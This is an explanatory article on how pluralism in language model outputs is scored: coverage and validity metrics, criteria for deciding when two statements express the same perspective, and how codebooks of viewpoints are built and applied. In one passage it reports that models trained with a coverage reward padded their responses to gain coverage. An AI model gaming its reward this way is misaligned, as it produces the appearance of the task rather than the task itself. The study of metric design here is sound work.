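# Counting Distinct Perspectives in Language Model Outputs: How Viewpoints Are Split or Merged, and How Well People and Machines Agree

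## What is counted when a language model is scored for pluralism?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of human writing. Its developers then train it further to behave in line with what people intend and value, a process called alignment. But people value different things, and a model that learns to give the answer most raters prefer may drop the others. Researchers who worry about this want models to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives.

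The most direct way to score a language model for pluralism is to list the perspectives people hold on a question and count how many appear in the model's answer. A perspective (or viewpoint) is a position on a question, with or without its reasons, that the evaluation counts as one item. Counting is simple once someone has decided what makes one item, but evaluations use quite different criteria for this.

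### Three kinds of pluralism

The usual vocabulary comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a proposal for how to define and measure pluralism in AI systems. They borrow the term "Overton window" from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time, and they rebuild it from two kinds of answer. An answer is *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Either condition is enough, though a developer may add restrictions from above, for instance on safety grounds. The Overton window of a question *x* is then the set of all its reasonable answers:

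$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

A model has *Overton pluralism* if it gives every answer in the Overton window instead of picking one. It can give these answers as a set of responses or synthesise them in a single response. A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully take on a particular perspective, value or group's outlook on request. A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer about as often as a stated population does.

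*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work up to October 2026, uses an invented city to distinguish Overton pluralism from distributional pluralism. In this city, 50% of people want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. Overton pluralism requires all three positions to appear, and distributional pluralism requires them to appear in those proportions. Only four of the 29 works that met the survey's stricter criteria pursue Overton pluralism, so the literature on counting perspectives is still small.

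The definition of the window leaves the evaluator to decide how large a "significant swath" has to be and when two answers count as the same. For the first decision, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, clustering their answers by similarity of meaning, and then polling people on which answers are reasonable or setting a minimum level of support. The second decision requires grouping different wordings of the same answer before the definition can be applied, because the set of all reasonable answers, read literally, contains every possible wording of each one, and no response could include them all.

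The choice of which answers to admit also interacts with the choice of how finely to split them. Suppose an evaluator admits any answer that at least 5% of respondents volunteer, and 12% object to a policy on behalf of local business. Counted as one answer, the objection qualifies. If the evaluator splits the same responses into lost customers, late deliveries and falling rents, at 4% each, none of the three qualifies.

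### Eight statements about cars

Suppose a survey on the question "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" has produced eight statements.

| Label | Side | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | For | The air gets cleaner. |
| S2 | For | Emissions fall. |
| S3 | For | Fewer pedestrians die. |
| S4 | For | The streets get quieter. |
| S5 | Against | Shops lose customers. |
| S6 | Against | A ban cuts disabled people off. |
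| S7 | Against | Commuters without public transport lose out. |
| S8 | Conditional | Ban cars only once public transport is good enough. |

All eight statements could plausibly pass the test for a reasonable answer. They count as three perspectives if only the side they take matters, eight if each statement is counted separately, and several numbers in between are defensible. S1 and S2 both concern exhaust emissions, but a parent worried about asthma may care about S1 and not S2. S7 and S8 are based on the same worry about public transport but take different sides.

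### Coverage, validity and weighted coverage

The *reference set* is the list of perspectives that the evaluator expects a response to cover. Call it *R*, and call the set of perspectives that the model's response expresses *M*. Wu and Bodhwani set out two basic measures:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M|}$$

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in", and *M* ∩ *R* is the set of perspectives in both the response and the reference set. Coverage is the share of people's perspectives that the model expresses. Validity is the share of the model's perspectives that people support. In information retrieval, these are called recall and precision, which Sorensen and colleagues had already proposed for this purpose.

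Neither coverage nor validity is much use alone. A response that lists every claim anyone could make about cars will have a coverage of 1, and only its low validity will show that something is wrong. A response that gives only one popular opinion has perfect validity but poor coverage.

Plain coverage treats a perspective that 60% of people hold and one that 2% hold as equals. *Weighted coverage* counts each in proportion to its following. If *w<sub>p</sub>* is the share of people who hold perspective *p*, then

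$$\text{Weighted coverage} = \frac{\sum_{p \,\in\, M \cap R} w_p}{\sum_{p \,\in\, R} w_p}$$

Unweighted and weighted scores can differ widely. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a gun-control example in which a response with two of six viewpoints scores 0.33 unweighted but about 0.66 weighted, because roughly two thirds of participants hold one of those two viewpoints.

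Researchers disagree about whether a score based on the Overton window should weight viewpoints by how common they are. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, a test built from Reddit threads that mostly scores whether a viewpoint is present, regardless of its popularity. A reviewer objected that the Overton window concerns prevalence, so the percentages should count. Mundada, Surana and colleagues replied that work on language models has generally left the window unweighted. They are right about the convention, and the unweighted score has a real advantage because it registers the loss of a minority view, which weighting would make nearly invisible. However, duplicate viewpoints distort the unweighted score much more.

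Listing the same perspective twice in the reference set can change a response's coverage even though the response stays the same. If the set has four distinct perspectives and a response expresses two of them, coverage is 0.5. If a careless evaluator lists one of the expressed perspectives again in other words, coverage rises to 3/5, or 0.6. If the repeated perspective is one that the response missed, coverage falls to 2/5, or 0.4. Validity is instead distorted by duplicates in the model's output. A response with one supported and one unsupported perspective has a validity of 0.5, but if it states the supported one in three different ways and the evaluator counts each, validity rises to 3/4, or 0.75. Duplicates in the reference set affect weighted coverage less. As long as each person counts towards only one of the two copies, the copies' weights add up to the weight of the original, and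 a response that expresses both or neither gets the correct score.

Lists of perspectives often contain duplicates. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) adapted a collection of everyday situations, each with a list of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. Of 31,028 situations, 16,123 (52%) had at least one redundant perspective.

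The same paper also reports training small models with a reward for coverage. Without a second reward for keeping perspectives distinct, responses kept getting longer as training went on, which the paper interprets as padding to gain coverage. The longer responses did not score higher on a separate test of how well the output matched the references. On questions with five reference perspectives, the model trained without the second reward scored 53.9, against 54.6 for the model trained with it.

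### From text to score in four steps

Computing any of these fractions means cutting the text into units, grouping the units into perspectives, deciding whether a response expresses each perspective, and then averaging the results.

A *unit* is the piece of text that receives a label, such as a clause, a sentence, a claim or a whole response. Mundada and colleagues break Reddit comments into "atomic, non-overlapping claims", so a comment that praises both the clean air and the quiet would yield two units. Splitting text this way already requires a judgement about sameness, because whoever does it must decide whether "cleaner air and lower emissions" is one claim or two.

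Evaluators can partly check how well a text has been split into claims. *What and Whose Knowledge? (2025)*, a study of the diversity of knowledge in model outputs, had two annotators rate from 1 to 5 how fully the original text supported each extracted claim and count the claims that the extraction had missed. A language model's labels for the same task correlated with the human labels at 0.6 for the support ratings and 0.68 for missing claims. These checks catch invented and missing claims, but they don't determine how small a claim should be.

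**Grouping** involves most of the judgement about which units are the same. Many pipelines start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. A program can then measure how similar two units are and merge those whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Fu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.65, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, to flag possible duplicates. They then asked a language model three times whether the two sentences expressed the same meaning or perspective, and took the majority answer.

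In one case, they merged several legal and moral perspectives on the same situation as redundant because all of them came down to a violation of property rights. A lawyer might well object that "this is illegal" and "this is wrong" are different reasons, and that many people accept one without the other.

A reviewer of PluralEval asked whether some of its clusters might be paraphrases of each other, such as "morally right" and "socially acceptable according to norms". The response was that human annotators had preferred PluralEval's clusters to those of a leading alternative method 65.5% of the time. This is evidence that PluralEval's method is the better of the two, but it does not establish that its clusters are distinct. Language models do not reliably judge this either, since they tended to find too many opinions in *PERSPECTRA (2026)*, a benchmark that asks them to count the distinct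 opinions in a text.

The choice of unit also affects the grouping. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives (2026)* clusters the sentences of reviews into "aspects", then clusters the reviews by how often each aspect occurs in them. A perspective in this scheme is a typical *combination* of points. Applied to the car question, it would put a person who raises S1, S5 and S8 in a different group from one who raises S1 alone, whereas a scheme that groups only sentences would record that both mention clean air.

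**Matching.** Next the evaluator decides whether the response expresses each perspective in the reference set. This is another judgement about sameness, now between the response and a listed perspective. Early automatic scores relied on entailment, where one text, if true, makes another true. *Modular Pluralism (2024)* used a model trained to detect entailment and reported the percentage of listed values that this model found reflected in a response. Newer work often uses a general-purpose language model instead.

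Mundada and colleagues tested their judge on 100 pairs, half of which it had labelled as matches, and it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it was too lenient and accepted opinions on the same topic that were subtly different. The researchers argue that comparisons between models still hold because the leniency applies to all of them, but this would require it to apply equally. A lenient judge might credit a model that writes "a ban would make the centre healthier" with S1 and perhaps S3, while a model that makes one precise claim has less to gain from leniency.

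Similarity scores have a related flaw. If each sentence in a response is matched to the nearest item in the reference set, several sentences can match the same item, and stock phrases can make one sentence look close to several items. Fu and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if each is the other's best match, and then remove both from further matching. When they used this rule to compute the training reward, the resulting model scored 54.6 on questions with five reference perspectives, against 39.4 without the rule. But a sentence that expresses both S1 and S2 can then earn credit for only one of them, unless it was split in two at the first step.

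The last step is to average over questions, and sometimes over responses as well. This requires deciding what counts as "the response", but no new judgement about which viewpoints are the same. One PluralEval experiment pooled several samples from a model and counted the viewpoints they covered together. A reviewer pointed out that a user normally sees one response, so the average coverage of single responses would be closer to real use. The definition of Overton pluralism permits both readings, and pooled coverage is never lower than the average coverage of the individual samples.

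The mean also depends on how the evaluator grouped the perspectives. Each question usually has equal weight, however many perspectives it has. A model that leaves out one perspective therefore loses a third of the marks on a question divided into three perspectives, but an eighth on a question divided into eight.

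## When do two statements express the same perspective?

Splitting, grouping and matching all require a rule for when two statements count as the same perspective. Five rules cover most of the research. Depending on the rule, two statements express the same perspective if they take the same side, give the same reason, appeal to the same value or frame, entail each other, or are endorsed by the same people.

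### Five criteria of sameness

A *stance* is the side a text takes on a stated target: for, against or neither. If statements with the same stance express the same perspective, all statements on one side of a question count as one perspective. This definition suits a check on whether a voter guide covers both sides of a yes-or-no referendum. It is also comparatively easy to apply. In tests for *PERSPECTRA*, people had to identify which opinion a paragraph elaborated. They chose the right opinion 90.6% of the time and an opinion on the right side 94.3% of the time. The language model Qwen3-8B scored 83.6% and 92.4%. But the definition ignores every difference within a side. S1 (cleaner air) and S3 (fewer pedestrian deaths) count as one perspective, so a response can leave out pedestrian deaths without lowering its score.

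Grouping statements by reason separates them more finely. In *Using Summarization to Discover Argument Facets in Online Ideological Dialog*, Misra, Anand and colleagues (2017) use *facet* to mean a specific issue that recurs in many arguments, such as whether the death penalty deters crime. They had crowd workers rate pairs of arguments from 0 (different topics) to 5 (the same meaning in other words). A pair could score 4 if one argument was more specific than the other, and 3 if the arguments took opposite sides on the same facet.

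Facets work best when many people make one point in different words. Misra, Ecker and Walker (2017), in *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*, give six sentences about gun control that all express the claim that criminals will have guns even if the law forbids it. But reasons often overlap. One paragraph in *PERSPECTRA* defends trophy hunting on the grounds that it pays for conservation and brings money to local communities. This paragraph fits two separate entries in the list of opinions, one for conservation and one for local communities.

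A *frame* is broader. *Modeling Frames in Argumentation* (Ajjour, Alshomary and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the set of arguments that share an aspect, such as economics or rights. Values are separate from frames, since two people can both talk about health while one cares about personal freedom and the other about protecting the weak. *PAKT* (2024), a tool for analysing debates, therefore labels arguments with both 15 general frames and human values such as security and self-direction. Frames and values help identify types of consideration missing from a response, for instance when every point about cars concerns money. They fail to distinguish opposing sides that appeal to the same frame or value. Ajjour and colleagues quote one argument that legal abortion gives women a basic right over their bodies and another that abortion violates human rights. Both belong to the rights frame but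 express different perspectives.

Two-way entailment comes from research on how to tell when a language model is unsure of an answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) sampled several answers to a question and grouped those with the same meaning. They counted two answers as having the same meaning if a reader could infer each from the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) gives a formal version, in which two texts are equivalent if they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Comparing them only in the actual situation would make all true statements equivalent.

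The criterion works best on short factual answers. Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets, and their classifier matched these labels about 93% and 95% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared entailment-based groups with those made by human annotators and found pairwise agreement of 0.80 to 0.89.

With opinions, two-way entailment splits too much. "The air gets cleaner, especially near schools" entails S1, but S1 does not entail it, so they count as two perspectives. Entailment classifiers can even separate statements that mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested an entailment model on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence with the same content.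 The model gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29. General-purpose embeddings had the opposite fault and gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91, because the rest of the wording matched.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that compares answers in light of the question, and it improved the detection of unreliable answers in 120 of 126 settings. But they built their training data on the assumption that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is sensible for questions about capitals, but wrong for questions about car bans, which have several different reasonable answers.

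The last criterion ignores the text and looks at who agrees with it. If *E<sub>A</sub>* is the set of people who endorse statement A, one measure of overlap is

$$O(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

Suppose 40 of 100 residents endorse S1, 38 endorse S2 and 36 endorse both. Since 42 residents endorse at least one of the statements, the overlap is 36/42, or 0.86, and an evaluator might merge the two. Measuring overlap helps when analysts cannot agree on whether a distinction matters, because it shows whether residents respond differently to the two statements. But the result depends on the population. If a campaign about asthma raises support for S1 to 60 and changes nothing else, the overlap falls to 36/62, or 0.58, although neither statement's meaning has changed. The criterion can also merge unrelated reasons. In a polarised city, the people who worry about shops (S5) may also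 be the ones who worry about commuters (S7) because they vote for the same party.

### Four hard pairs

The criteria disagree on each of these pairs.

| Pair | Stance | Reason | Value or frame | Two-way entailment | Same supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars so that everyone can enjoy the centre." / "Ban cars to keep outsiders away." | Same | Different | Different | Different | Probably different |
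| "Fewer people would drive in, so ban cars." / "Fewer people would drive in, so don't ban cars." | Different | Same | Same frame, different values | Different | Different |
| "A ban shuts some people out." / "A ban cuts disabled people off." | Same | Nearly the same | Same | Different | Depends on the population |
| "Ban cars, because the air will get cleaner." / "Probably ban cars, because the air will get cleaner." | Same, if strength is ignored | Same | Same | Different | Depends on how many are unsure |

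The pair with opposed values is easy to produce deliberately. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes a system that writes arguments for a given side while controlling which morals they appeal to. Counting such arguments as one perspective does little harm if the only question is whether to have a ban, but the two groups of supporters want opposite things when the city has to decide who gets a permit.

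Researchers disagree about whether two statements with opposite conclusions can express the same perspective. Misra, Ecker and Walker assign the same facet to an argument that gun bans failed because countries with bans still have gun deaths and an argument that tight controls leave the writer's country with far less gun crime. They prefer this approach to entailment because two arguments can contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. That is a good reason to show the two arguments side by side but a poor reason to count them as one perspective, because a response that gave only the case against gun control would then get full credit.

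The special case entails the general claim, but not vice versa. Anyone who thinks a ban cuts disabled people off should also accept that it shuts some people out, so supporters of the special case are a subset of those who support the general claim. If 30 people endorse the special case and 60 endorse the general claim, the overlap is 0.5. The pair would probably get a 4 on the facet scale.

Confidence raised a practical problem when Chen, Khashabi and colleagues (2019) built PERSPECTRUM, an early and much-used collection of perspectives described in *Seeing Things from a Different Angle*. Crowd workers labelled each perspective as supporting, mildly supporting, opposing or mildly opposing a claim, or as invalid. The researchers merged the mild labels with the strong ones before measuring agreement. Merging is reasonable for statements hedged with "probably", but the mild labels were also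 meant for conditional arguments. S8, which accepts a ban only once public transport is good enough, could therefore be counted as plain support.

PERSPECTRUM in effect groups statements by both stance and reason. It contains 907 claims and 11,164 perspectives, which came from debate websites, web searches and crowd workers' paraphrases. An expert checked that perspectives making the same point about a claim were in the same cluster. Unlike paraphrase, sameness here always depends on the claim. "Buses are too slow" and "Buses are too rare" make much the same point about a car ban, that people have no good alternative. But if the claim is that the city should buy more buses, the first statement opposes it and the second supports it.

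Two expert annotators judged whether pairs of perspectives were equivalent for a sample of ten claims, and scored 83.7 on F1, a measure that balances precision and recall. BERT, a leading language model at the time, scored 63.7. Its precision was close to the annotators' (85.3 against 87.5), but it found only about half of the equivalent pairs, so its main error was treating equivalent perspectives as distinct. The human score may slightly overstate how well the criterion works, because about 40% of the perspectives are paraphrases that crowd workers wrote on request, and these are easier to recognise as equivalent than statements of the same point that two strangers wrote independently.

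### Similarity is not transitive

Counting usually requires a *partition*, which puts each statement in exactly one group. A relation "is the same perspective as", written ~, produces a partition only if every statement is the same as itself, if A ~ B implies B ~ A, and if the relation is transitive:

$$A \sim B \;\text{ and }\; B \sim C \;\Rightarrow\; A \sim C$$

Stance labels and perfect two-way entailment meet these conditions, but resemblance does not. A judge who overlooks differences in detail will match the general claim G, "A ban shuts some people out", with both S6 (disabled people) and S7 (commuters without public transport), yet S6 and S7 are about different people with different needs. *VISTA* (2026), a method for auditing models that process images and text, uses an entailment judge of this kind, with instructions to ignore differences in wording or level of detail.

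The number of perspectives then depends on the procedure. Kuhn and colleagues' algorithm compares each new text only with the first member of each existing group. If the statements arrive in the order S6, G, S7, then G joins S6, but S7 doesn't match S6 and starts a second group. If G arrives first, S6 and S7 both join it, and there is only one group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice. They were grouping short factual answers, where it is usually clear whether two answers mean the same thing.

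*VISTA* avoids the dependence on order by linking every matching pair and treating each connected chain as one group. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), a paper on making model outputs more diverse, does the same but replaces entailment with a looser test of similarity. The drawback is that S6 and S7 count as one perspective only because G is in the data, so removing G *raises* the count from one to two.

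Reimers, Schiller and colleagues (2019), in *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, collected human similarity ratings for 3,595 pairs of arguments on 28 topics. Transitivity failed in 376 of 1,714 cases (21.9%), meaning that A was similar to B and B to C, but A was not similar to C. Some of these failures are probably noise, since six experts who rated a sample of the pairs had an agreement score of only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers also counted "some similarity" as similar, and a loose threshold makes long chains more likely.

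But Reimers and colleagues point to a cause that better raters would not remove: one argument can address several aspects of a topic. When they forced human ratings into non-overlapping groups, the human score fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

In *Automatic Identification and Naming of Overlapping and Topic-specific Argumentation Frames*, Schindler, Aicher and colleagues (2025) let arguments belong to more than one group. About one in five arguments in the collection they used has two frames. Allowing overlap describes the material better, but the evaluator then has to decide whether an argument with two frames earns credit for both. Another option is to keep the degrees of similarity without forming groups, as Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) did in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*.

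### Arguments form hierarchies

Even with perfect judgements of sameness, researchers would still have to choose the level of detail at which to count perspectives. On the debate site Kialo, users place pros and cons under a claim, and each of these can have pros and cons of its own. *PERSPECTRA* uses the opinions that Kialo lists for 100 topics, with 4 to 18 per topic. Including pros and cons from deeper levels of the debates would have given more.

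Other systems also use hierarchies. *Indicative Summarization of Long Discussions* (2023) uses frames as headings and puts one or more groups of arguments under each. *Beyond True or False* (2025) breaks a disputed claim into aspects and attaches perspectives to them. For a claim about vaccines, the aspects include what long-term studies exist and how scientists assess genetic effects. Ajjour and colleagues kept "business" and "US business" as separate labels in their data because the narrower one might be its own frame.

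The eight statements about cars can be grouped at three levels.

| Level | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | For (S1, S2, S3, S4); against (S5, S6, S7); conditional (S8) | 3 |
| Theme | Pollution (S1, S2); street life (S3, S4); trade (S5); access (S6, S7); condition (S8) | 5 |
| Reason | Each statement on its own | 8 |

These groupings are nested, because every theme lies within one stance and every reason within one theme. Each describes the same material correctly. An evaluator can also mix levels, for instance by splitting the case for a ban into four reasons while leaving the case against it whole. The supporting side allows five divisions (keep it whole, or split it into two themes and then split either, both or neither of them). The opposing side allows three, and S8 stands alone. That makes 5 × 3 = 15 ways to divide eight short statements while respecting the nesting, with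 totals from three to eight. Mixed levels are the main concern because they give one side of a debate more items than the other.

Different groupings can also have the same number of groups. Schindler and colleagues define frames without regard to stance, so S7 and S8 belong together because both are about public transport. If S6 then stands alone, there are again five groups, but one of them contains both an opponent and a conditional supporter of the ban.

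### Does the purpose settle the matter?

The right criterion arguably depends only on what the count is for. An editor checking whether a broadcast was balanced needs to count stances. A city official needs to count reasons, because a permit for disabled drivers answers S6 and a new bus line answers S7. A mediator may care more about values, which can reveal that opponents want similar things. For removing duplicates from a reference list, two-way entailment is the safest choice because it merges only rewordings when applied strictly. When a score is meant to reflect how opinion is divided in a particular population, it makes sense to ask who endorses which statements.

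The research gives this view some support. Ruckdeschel and Wiedemann, in *Boundary detection and categorization of argument aspects via supervised learning*, note that the same data can yield different sets of categories that only partly overlap. Schindler and colleagues report that there is no general guideline for creating frames. Misra, Ecker and Walker observe that editors of debate sites often reorganise their lists, and suggest that new facets arise over time. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* describes the right level of detail as dependent on context.

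Still, some divisions are better grounded than others whatever the purpose. "The air gets cleaner" and "The air becomes cleaner" express the same perspective for any purpose. Another test that does not depend on anyone's aims is whether the same evidence would undermine both statements. A fuel that produced no soot but just as much carbon dioxide would weaken the clean-air argument but not the climate argument. So S1 and S2 are separate reasons if "emissions" means greenhouse gases, even if an evaluator has grounds for reporting them together.

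Evidence is mixed on whether people draw the same boundaries between perspectives. In *PERSPECTRA*, people did well at matching paragraphs to a list of opinions they were given. When they had to count the distinct opinions in a text without a list, they gave the exact number only 44% of the time and were off by about one on average. Part of the difference must come from the difficulty of the texts, which mix several elaborations of each opinion. Still, the results suggest that people can apply someone else's distinctions between opinions much more easily than they can find those distinctions themselves.

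The two views are largely compatible. The purpose determines which criterion to use, but a grouping can still be wrong once the criterion is chosen. An official who groups S6 and S7 as "access problems" and responds with a bus line that has no wheelchair ramps has made a factual mistake. The purpose also has to be fixed before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a developer whose model mentions one argument for each side could decide afterwards to count by stance because that makes the model score well.

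For Overton pluralism, the most defensible default is the criterion behind PERSPECTRUM, which treats two statements as the same perspective if they take the same side for the same reason. Matching statements by stance alone would let a model pass with one argument per side, and requiring two-way entailment would penalise it for leaving out rewordings of the same argument.

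## How is a codebook of perspectives built, and why do its users still disagree?

To count perspectives by side and reason, different people must be able to sort the same texts in the same way. Evaluators usually write a *codebook*, which is a list of categories with definitions, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and examples. Each category is a *code*, and a *coder* is a person or model that assigns codes to units of text. The list can serve as the reference set, so every decision to split, merge or omit a code can change a model's coverage.

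### From sample texts to a frozen codebook

The method comes from social scientists who analyse interviews. They rarely publish the details, but two papers describe them. Kurasaki (2000), in *Intercoder Reliability for Validating Conclusions Drawn from Open-Ended Interview Data*, studied what being Japanese American meant to 20 people whose families had lived in the United States for three generations. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013), in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, worked with 101 interviews at think tanks and government research units.

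Building a codebook starts with a sample of texts, which for the car question could be letters to newspapers, replies to a council consultation and online comments. The sample should include texts by people with different reasons to care, because coders can only find views that appear in it. A codebook based on a cycling forum would probably lack S5, S6 and S7 (the objections about shops, disabled people and commuters).

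The team then fixes the unit of text to be coded. Campbell and colleagues found that one coder would label a single paragraph while the other also included the two or three paragraphs before it. The lead researcher therefore bracketed the passages to code, deleted his own codes and gave the bracketed copy to his assistant. Kurasaki thought that dividing the text in advance imposed too much interpretation, so her coders marked passages freely, and she checked whether they had used the same codes at or near randomly chosen lines. Fixed units are safer for counting perspectives, because a coder who splits a passage in two may count two perspectives where another coder counts one. However, the second coder can infer from the brackets that each marked passage contains something to code.

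The team then does open coding, writing a short note on each point without a fixed list. For the car question, the notes might include "asthma", "noise at night" and "where do vans unload?" Kurasaki's team of three annotated five transcripts together until they agreed on the notes, and she annotated the other 15 alone.

The team then sorts similar notes into groups. This gave Kurasaki 29 themes. When the team read all the passages for each theme together, they found more duplicates and reduced the list to 18. The list fell to 17 after the coders in training asked to drop "searching for a sense of community", because it repeated a theme about belonging to an ethnic or racial community.

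Each remaining code needs a written entry. Columbia University's *Step IV Generate a Coding Manual* lists the standard parts: a name, a definition, when to use the code, when not to use it, and an example. An entry for S6 could look like this, with a near miss added:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Against: disabled access |
| Definition | The writer opposes a ban on private cars in the city centre because it would make the centre harder or impossible for disabled people to reach. |
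| Use when | The text mentions disabled people, or someone whose health makes walking, cycling or public transport impractical. Ignore hedges such as "probably". |
| Do not use when | The problem is poor public transport that would affect any traveller (use "Against: commuters"). The text says only that a ban shuts people out, without saying whom (use "Against: access, general"). The writer accepts a ban with permits for disabled drivers (use "Conditional: exemptions"). |
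| Example | "My mother can't walk from the bus stop, so she'd never see the market again." |
| Near miss | "There's no bus home after my night shift." (use "Against: commuters") |

Two of the codes mentioned under "Do not use when" are not among the original eight statements. Writing exclusion rules often reveals missing codes, because a response that nearly fits one code but is excluded from it needs another. Under this entry, a response that says only "a ban shuts some people out" earns no credit for disabled access.

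Two or more coders then apply the draft to the same texts without consulting each other. The team compares the results, revises the entries and tries again on new texts. Campbell and colleagues used 11 transcripts, about a tenth of their material. Their codebook had 60 codes, too many to keep in mind at once, so they divided it in half and went through each transcript twice.

When the results are good enough, the team freezes the codebook and codes the rest of the material. Campbell and colleagues coded all 101 transcripts from scratch at this point, so that none kept labels from an earlier version. In an evaluation of language models, the team should choose the purpose and freeze the codebook before anyone sees the scores.

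### When to split a code and when to merge two

A good working rule is to split a code if the evaluation should score its members differently. Suppose a code for "access problems" contains S6 (disabled people) and S7 (commuters without public transport), and a response mentions only commuters. If the evaluator thinks the response has left something out, the code is too broad.

Two codes should merge if coders confuse them *and* the evaluation doesn't need the distinction. For example, coders would struggle to assign "businesses will suffer" to either "shops lose customers" or "restaurants lose customers", and few evaluations need to separate those two. Coders may also confuse S1 and S2, but these are separate reasons if "emissions" means greenhouse gases. In that case, a clearer definition and a rule for texts that don't specify which emissions they mean would work better than merging the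 codes.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use*, made similar decisions in a codebook of what school staff ask an AI tool to do. They merged "create quiz" with "generate formative assessment", but kept "inquiry-based learning" and "project-based learning" apart because they are close but distinct. They also put "Gallery Walk", a classroom activity, under the broader category of collaborative learning.

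Merging codes can raise agreement. Campbell and colleagues' coders agreed 65% of the time on the nine broad codes and 54% on all 60. The team merged or dropped unreliable codes several times, as methodologists commonly advise, but warned against simplifying until the codes miss important meanings. If the only code were "opinion about cars", coders would agree almost perfectly, but every response would be counted as containing one perspective.

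### When to stop looking for new views

The usual stopping rule is *saturation*. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* lists several definitions, including the point at which new information changes the codebook little or not at all. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can’t Get No) Saturation*, uses a stricter definition that requires the sample to contain every code in the population at least once. Researchers can check this in a simulation, where they know all the codes, but not in a real study.

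In van Rijnsoever's simulations, the sample size needed for saturation depended more on the average probability of observing a code than on the number of codes. If a share *p* of texts expresses a view and a researcher draws *n* texts at random, the chance of seeing the view at least once is

$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Share of texts with the view | Chance of seeing it in 15 texts | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
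|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | 9 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 2% | 26% | 149 |

*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* cites research that found 12 to 16 interviews sufficient, and other work showing that small samples reveal only the most common themes. Both findings can be true, because a codebook can stop changing long before it includes the rare views. If it lacks only one view, which 2% of texts express, there is an 82% chance that none of the next ten texts will express that view, and the team will conclude that it has reached saturation.

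Finer codes make this problem worse. In the earlier example, 12% of respondents objected on behalf of local business. A sample of 15 has an 85% chance of including at least one of them. If the team splits the objection into three codes, each raised by 4% of respondents, the chance of seeing any particular one falls to 46%.

If the reference set lacks a rare view, the evaluation penalises a model for expressing it, because the model gains no coverage and loses validity. Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for people likely to say something new. In van Rijnsoever's simulations, choosing sources this way reached saturation with significantly fewer sources than random sampling did. A code for "other" also helps, as long as someone reads what ends up in it.

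### Why coders disagree

Some disagreements arise before anyone chooses a code. In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, a study of people's written answers about their diets, two coders first decided how many units each answer contained. Their agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. After the lead author settled the units, the coders assigned them to categories with a kappa of 0.88.

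Coders who agree on the unit may still code it differently if it contains several views. In *Designing Categories for a Mixed-Method Research on Competence Development and Professional Identity*, a study of nursing education, one coder gave every segment a single code, while the other gave two codes to seven segments. A codebook can prevent this disagreement by stating whether coders may assign more than one code. They should be allowed to when counting perspectives, because a single code leaves out whichever view the coder finds less prominent.

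Vague boundaries between categories are harder to fix. *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories* reports that raters variously classified "mangroves" as a species, as trees and as an ecosystem. Discussion explained the disagreements over ambiguous categories but did not always resolve them. For the car question, "delivery vans can't get in" could be about trade or about access, and both readings are reasonable unless the codebook has a rule for choosing between them.

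Other texts only imply a view. "Have you ever tried to get a wheelchair onto the number 9 bus?" does not mention a ban, but most readers would take it as an objection to one. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five language models applied the codebook for school staff to 2,560 messages. For each code, the researchers measured how far people and models agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.63 for grading, which coders can recognise from the wording. It was below 0.2 for about 35 of the 72 codes, and these generally required coders to infer the writer's intent or recognise a teaching method. A codebook can include a rule to ignore anything unstated, but this would exclude irony, rhetorical questions and much of how people argue.

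Coders also disagree because of simple mistakes, such as selecting the wrong code or overlooking a sentence. *Ten practices for successful study coding in research syntheses* recommends sending coders a list of their disagreements before they meet, so they can check for such mistakes. A third team member joins the discussion of any case the two coders cannot easily settle.

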